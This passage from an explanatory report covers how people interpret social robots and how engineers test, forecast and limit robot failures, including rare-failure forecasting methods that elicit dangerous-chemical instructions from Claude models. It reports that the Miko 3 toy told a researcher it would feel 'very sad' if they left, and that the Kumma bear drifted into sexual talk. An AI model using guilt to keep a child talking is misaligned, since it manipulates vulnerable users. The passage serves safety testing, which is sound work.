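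Where a robot stands also affects what people ask it. The supermarket robot that recommended a wine but could not say where to find it stood beside a poster advertising its wine advice. Axelsson and colleagues suggest that customers expected directions because a person who can recommend a bottle in a shop can usually find it too. People tend to assume that abilities go together in robots as they do in humans. Engineers work from a list of functions on which "recommend a wine" and "find a shelf" are separate items, so they can easily overlook a question that almost every customer will ask.

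A robot's appearance does not always affect how people respond to it. In *Do as I say*, Mubin and Bartneck (2015) had people play a game with two Lego robots that moved identically, one with a face and arms and one without. They found no effect of the robot's body on how people behaved or on how humanlike or intelligent they thought it was. But both robots were obviously made of Lego, and some participants did not perceive them as different, so the result is weak evidence about how people would respond to a robot with Sophia's face.

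### How people interpret a surprise

When a machine does something unexpected, people may attribute a mind to it to make sense of its behaviour. Waytz and colleagues (2010) and Eyssel and colleagues (2011) reported experiments supporting this idea. Mubin and Bartneck wanted to test the effects of unpredictability with a robot that people could operate, because some earlier research had relied on questionnaires or on a picture of a robot with accompanying text.

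Their participants gave spoken commands to steer a robot past coloured checkpoints and make it shoot balls at a target. A hidden operator listened and pressed the buttons. Each person played with one of four kinds of robot behaviour:

| | Robot completed the task correctly | Robot made uncorrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | obeyed every command | always did the opposite of one particular command, such as "turn left" |
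| Unpredictable | got 30% of commands wrong, at random, then corrected itself and apologised | got 30% of commands wrong, at random |

After the game, each participant helped to "calibrate" the robot's hearing by listening to pairs of tones and saying whether they were the same. The tones always differed, and the task ended only when the participant said they matched. The researchers measured people's patience with the robot by how long they spent on this tedious task.

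People who had played with a predictable robot kept going for longer. They also finished the game sooner, used fewer commands and waited longer between them. Some people whose robot always turned the wrong way stopped using the turn command.

The study analysed only 23 people and didn't fully separate unpredictability from error. Half of the predictable robots made no mistakes, while every unpredictable robot got 30% of commands wrong, though some corrected themselves. Participants may have lost patience because of the number of mistakes rather than because they couldn't foresee them. A cleaner test would give both kinds of robot the same number of errors and vary only whether the errors followed a pattern.

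Participants also rated the unpredictable robots as somewhat more humanlike. The evidence for this is weak, with a p-value of 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time if predictability had no effect. But the result is consistent with the earlier picture study, in which people thought a robot more humanlike when they found it unpredictable. So people apparently can have less patience with a robot even when they find it more humanlike.

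Mubin and Bartneck suspect that how people react to unpredictable behaviour depends on the robot's role. Their participants needed the robot to obey so they could win a game, whereas other researchers had found that people enjoyed unpredictable behaviour in Sony's robot dog Aibo and in an opponent in a competitive game. A strange answer from Sophia may entertain a talk show audience, but a similar answer from the museum robot would annoy a visitor looking for the toilet.

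How people interpret a surprise can affect what they say next. Someone who blames an odd reply on a bad microphone will probably repeat the question more loudly, while someone who thinks the robot is sulking may ask what is wrong, and a language model will readily answer. When a PIRG researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it said it would feel "very sad" because it enjoyed their time together. A child who believes this may stay to comfort the robot and ask questions about its sadness that its makers never thought to test.

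## How engineers can test and limit what a robot will do

The makers of Miko 3 can have testers say goodbye to the toy a few hundred times and count how often it tries to keep them talking, even though they can't list every question a child might ask after it says it is sad. A company can use such counts to predict the range of things a robot will do and how often it will do each, and then decide whether the robot is ready for the public.

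### Defining a failure

Reviewers can count failures consistently only if the team has defined them precisely. "The robot says something inappropriate" is too open to interpretation. For the museum robot, the team could call a reply unacceptable if it gives directions that don't lead to the place the visitor asked for, or if it promises a movement the robot can't make. The team should count different kinds of failure separately, because a museum may tolerate a robot that sends one visitor in a thousand to the wrong toilet, but not one that sends them away from the fire exit.

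The team also has to choose a unit of exposure, such as a turn, a conversation or an hour, to measure how much the robot is used. If the robot fails on 1 turn in 1,000 and conversations last 20 turns, about 1 conversation in 50 contains a failure. Both figures describe the same robot, although the second sounds much worse. For collisions with the robot's arm, hours of movement near people would be a better unit than turns.

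### The rule of three

A test without any failures may just have been lucky. If the robot fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the robot failed 1% of the time, only about 5% of tests with 300 trials would have no failures. After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

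Suppose the museum robot has 50 conversations a day, each with 20 turns, on 250 days a year. That makes 250,000 turns.

| Turns tested without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 250 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 25 |
| 750,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 |

These figures are upper bounds, so a robot that passed 30,000 turns might never fail, but the test can't rule out 25 failures a year. To lower that bound to one failure a year, the team would need a test without failures that covered three times as many turns as the robot handles in a year. With real visitors this would take three years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the language model by then.

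If the robot fails once in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. If the team fixes the fault, it has to start counting again rather than report the other 299 trials as clean. The repaired robot is a different version, and the repair may have caused new faults, as the rule about injured hands did in the museum script.

### When a clean test misleads

Turns in the same conversation are often not independent. Once the teddy bear Kumma had begun to discuss sex, its next reply was much more likely to be unacceptable too. In such cases, it is safer to count conversations instead of turns. The 30,000 clean turns then count as 1,500 clean conversations, which gives an upper bound of 1 bad conversation in 500. At that rate, there would be 25 bad conversations in a year, and each could contain several bad replies.

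If the team asks 30 questions 1,000 times each, it learns a lot about how the answers vary, but it has still tested only 30 questions. Reviewers can also miss bad replies. If they miss half of them, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n.

A larger error can arise when the test questions differ from the real ones. Suppose the robot never fails with adults but fails on 1 in 500 questions from children. If children ask 300 of the 30,000 test questions, there is a 55% chance that the test will show no failures. The team would then expect at most 25 failures a year, but that estimate assumes that children will also ask 1% of the questions in the museum. If they ask 40%, the robot will fail about 200 times a year.

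Testing children's questions separately would solve this particular problem. But a team can do this only for groups of questions it has thought of.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to learn more from each test question. A single reply either fails or doesn't, but every question has some probability of producing a failure, which they call its elicitation probability. Two questions may both get 100 good answers, although one has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other of 1 in a billion. The method uses this difference:

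1. Draw test questions at random from the kind that people will ask, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to rarer questions.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line. If the line stays straight, every tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same proportion, which is a third in this invented example.

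| Number of questions | Probability of failure for the worst question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (10⁻²·⁶⁷) | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (10⁻¹·⁷⁸) | forecast |

The robot would almost certainly answer all 1,000 test questions well. The engineers would still learn to expect that, among 100,000 questions, there would be one that the robot answers badly about once in every 60 times it is asked.

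Jones and Tong's team tested the method on several Claude models, using questions written by a language model to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. The forecasts were too low, and so understated the risk, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. However, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate.

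For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could do in a single run of the model. This method misses harmful replies that are worded differently. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions and checked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts remained good, but the test required at least a million answers.

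*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to measure the probability of rare failures. Engineers steer the model towards harmful replies to make failures common, then correct for the steering. A harmful reply that the steering made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. This correction matters because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, engineers can find a failure without knowing how likely it is.

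The forecasts also assume that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source, an assumption that Jones and colleagues state but did not test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that if real use includes a rare kind of question missing from the test set, the line describes only the other questions, and the forecast can be much too low. At the museum, questions collected from tourists in March would reveal little about what schoolchildren ask in June when they dare each other to upset the robot.

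The two researchers then tried the method on real messages to chatbots, all marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

One suggestion is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. Training models so that their highest scores would lie closer to a straight line reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks. On the toxic messages, a gentler form of the training reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. A museum that rents its model can't retrain it, so it should treat a high forecast as a warning and a low one as weak reassurance.

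### What each kind of test reveals

No single kind of test covers all the sources of uncertainty in a robot.

| Test | What the museum's team does | What it reveals best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | sends each saved prompt to the language model 100 times | errors and random variation in one part | mismatches between parts |
| Whole-system test | plays recorded questions through a loudspeaker in the hall | effects of noise and timing, and mismatches between parts | questions nobody thought of |
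| Simulated users | has a second language model play the visitor | effects of long conversations | real voices and habits |
| Supervised pilot | lets visitors talk to the robot with a staff member beside it | what people actually ask and do | rare failures |
| Replay from a log | runs a recorded failure again | the cause of that failure | anything the log left out |

Component tests are the cheapest, but a robot can still fail afterwards, as the patient interview robot did with its developers' names.

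A whole-system test is slow because the robot has to listen, speak and move in real time. At 20 seconds per turn, 30,000 turns would take a week without a break. The team can best use this time by focusing on questions where timing or gestures matter, such as requests for directions, and repeating them in a quiet hall and a noisy one.

Unlike a list of questions, a simulated visitor can react to what the robot has just said. It can also talk to the robot for an hour every night, long enough to reveal safeguards that weaken after 30 or 40 minutes, as the AI panda's did. But simulated visitors are only as varied as the model and instructions behind them. One that writes complete, polite sentences is a poor test of how the robot will respond to a child who shouts half a question and runs off. Judging 30,000 replies at ten seconds each would take a person about 83 hours. The team could have another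 language model judge them, but would then have to estimate how many failures that model misses.

In a supervised pilot, the questions come from real visitors. At 1,000 turns a day, the museum would need 30 days to collect 30,000 turns. If the staff member stops a bad reply before anyone hears it, the team should still count it as a failure, because the robot may later have to run without supervision.

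Numbers from a pilot also leave out problems that nobody planned to measure. Axelsson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers write short accounts of interactions that went wrong, with plenty of detail at first, and then revise them several times. Without such an account, the case of the customer who ignored the wine robot's advice would appear in the data only as another successful recommendation.

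When a failure does occur, the engineers need a log from which they can replay it. For the visitor who asked about clocks and heard about clogs, the log should contain:

- the original sound and the transcript
- what the cameras detected
- the complete prompt, including any stored memories
- the versions and settings of all the software
- the model's reply, and anything a filter or an operator changed
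- the commands to the motors, with the time of each

An engineer can then replace "clogs" with "clocks" in the transcript, changing nothing else. If the robot now gives the scripted directions, the recogniser's mistake was necessary for the failure. If a hosted model produces a fault in about 1 reply in 200, then by the rule of three the engineer needs 600 fault-free replies after a repair to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below that.

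Engineers need more than a log of the robot's commands to know what it did, since RoboCafé's software logged replies as spoken while its speaker was off. Detailed logs also put visitors' privacy at risk. Privacy instructions were rare in the prompts that Ashok and colleagues examined, although several of the systems stored conversations or kept profiles of their users. A museum could reduce this risk by deleting recordings after a few days unless someone has reported a problem.

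### Six limits and what they cost

The strictest way to limit what a robot says is to give it a fixed script, but the robot then can't respond if the audience laughs or the previous speaker has just made the same joke.

Engineers can limit a robot to approved replies, so that it says only sentences somebody has already read. This makes the robot duller and leaves some questions unanswered. If the approved replies cover 80% of what visitors ask, the robot will be unable to answer about four questions in a conversation of 20.

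A filter lets the model write its own replies, but it also blocks some good ones. Suppose a filter catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly blocks 1% of good ones. If 1 reply in 10,000 is bad, the museum robot produces 25 bad replies a year, of which the filter stops 22 or 23. It also blocks about 2,500 good replies, or 10 a day, which is over 100 for every bad reply it stops. This may be worth it if the bad replies tell children where to find knives, but probably not if they give the wrong age for a clock.

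Filters also add delay. If a filter has to check a whole reply before the robot starts speaking, the visitor must wait for the whole reply to be generated. The team could check each sentence separately so that the robot can start sooner, but the filter might then approve "You'll find matches in the kitchen" before checking the next sentence, which is about lighting them.

Restricting a robot's movement often interferes less with its work than restricting its speech. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed reduces the energy in a collision by three quarters. However, a pointing gesture then takes twice as long and may finish after the sentence it belongs to. Keeping the arms still whenever someone is within reach prevents them from hitting anyone, but the robot then can't point for a visitor who has come close to hear better.

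An operator can judge a situation that no filter would recognise, but must be paid and slows the conversation. If approving each reply takes two seconds, 20 replies add 40 seconds. Typing replies takes longer still, as the transport robot's team found.

Operators are also likely to become inattentive. If 1 reply in 10,000 is bad, an operator who approves 1,000 a day will see a bad one about every ten working days. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023) directs manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which describes this job well. A team could ask the operator to check only replies about sensitive subjects, but the software would then have to recognise those subjects.

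An emergency stop is the last limit, and it works only on movement; it can't undo something the robot has said. On a robot with a fixed base, it can cut the power to the arms, but a walking robot whose motors lose power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. The Machinery Regulation requires the device to stop the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and allows it to trigger protective movements, so a walking robot could crouch first. The stop has to work in every operating mode. The Regulation describes it as a backup for other safeguards, not a replacement, which makes sense because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time.

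### A speech, an interview and a reception desk

The same robot needs different limits in different places.

| Setting | Suitable limits | What can still surprise the team |
|---|---|---|
| Speech on stage | fixed text, rehearsed gestures, a person at the emergency stop | a fall, overheating, someone climbing onto the stage |
| Press interview | approved replies on sensitive subjects, a model for the rest, an operator who approves every reply | an innocent reply that sounds terrible after a particular question |
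| Unattended reception desk | scripted directions and opening times, a filtered model for small talk, still arms when people are close, a button that calls a person | anything that 250,000 turns a year may bring |

The dullness of a fixed text matters little in a speech, because audiences expect speakers to have prepared. Engineers also have no reason to accept the risk of using a language model when nobody will ask the robot questions.

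An interview is short, so if the robot gives a bad reply on 1 turn in 1,000, the chance of one in a 30-turn interview is about 3%. But that rate comes from ordinary visitors, and a journalist may be hoping for a bad reply, so the team should estimate it again with colleagues who play hostile interviewers. An operator is affordable for half an hour and can stay alert for that long. A two-second delay before each reply is awkward on live television but easy to cut from a recording.

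At the reception desk, nobody is there to stop a bad reply, and the robot gives so many replies that rare failures are likely. When it is unsure, it should call a member of staff, even though this will annoy some visitors who asked a simple question in an unusual way.

### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A robot with powered arms or wheels will usually count as machinery, although the Regulation excludes some products, such as many household appliances. It covers hazards, defined as potential sources of "injury or damage to health", so it is much more relevant to the museum robot's arms than to its conversation.

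The Regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The European Union requires that:

- the control system doesn't make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space
- the system can record data about the decisions of safety software, and keeps the data for a year
- people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe

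The manufacturer has to include in its risk assessment any hazards it can foresee from the ways the machine's behaviour is intended to change. It also has to prevent the machine from changing its own settings or rules in ways that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. Neither requirement depends on predicting exactly what the robot will do. For example, the manufacturer doesn't need to know where a robot's hand will be in ten seconds, as long as it can guarantee that the hand will stay out of certain areas.

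One rule that bears closely on social robotics requires such machines, where relevant, to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures and facial expressions, and to explain their planned actions to operators. The Regulation uses "operator" for people who run, install, clean or repair a machine, so it is unclear whether a museum visitor who asks a robot a question would count.

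An outside organisation has to assess systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. If the museum robot uses a learned vision system to stop its arm when a person comes near, that system may need this assessment, but the language model that writes its jokes doesn't.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) adds that, when the system is built into a machine, the outside assessment covers only that system. The manufacturer is still responsible for assessing how the parts affect one another. The museum robot's wrong answer came from such interactions between five components that each worked.

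The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, says the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. It is unclear whether it covers a vision system that learned from data but hasn't changed since. The Regulation's preamble exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", which could include this system. But the exemption also seems to require that people programmed the software only to carry out certain automated functions, and nobody programmed the rules inside a trained network. The preamble justifies the outside assessment partly by such systems' opacity and dependence on data, and a trained network has both features even after it stops learning. The wider reading, which covers trained systems that no longer change, therefore seems more sensible, though manufacturers can't yet rely on it.

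Official help for manufacturers is still incomplete. Manufacturers who choose to follow harmonised standards, which are detailed technical rules, are legally presumed to have met the Regulation's requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reported in August 2026 that no such standards for AI were available yet under the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the first chapters of the official guide appeared that autumn, but the editors had not fully approved the part on AI-supported safety functions.

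The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to move the requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, under a law that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to a note by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), the new requirements must reflect several elements, including risk management, monitoring of products after their sale, and reports of serious incidents. Until AI standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

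The rules are looser for robots at trade fairs and demonstrations, where Sophia and its competitors often appear. The preamble of the Machinery Regulation says that exhibitors should be able to display machines that don't meet the requirements, provided they tell people so, because this "would not present any safety risk". The Unitree H1 that staggered towards a visitor in Tianjin and the Russian humanoid that fell over in Moscow were both on public display, though outside the EU.
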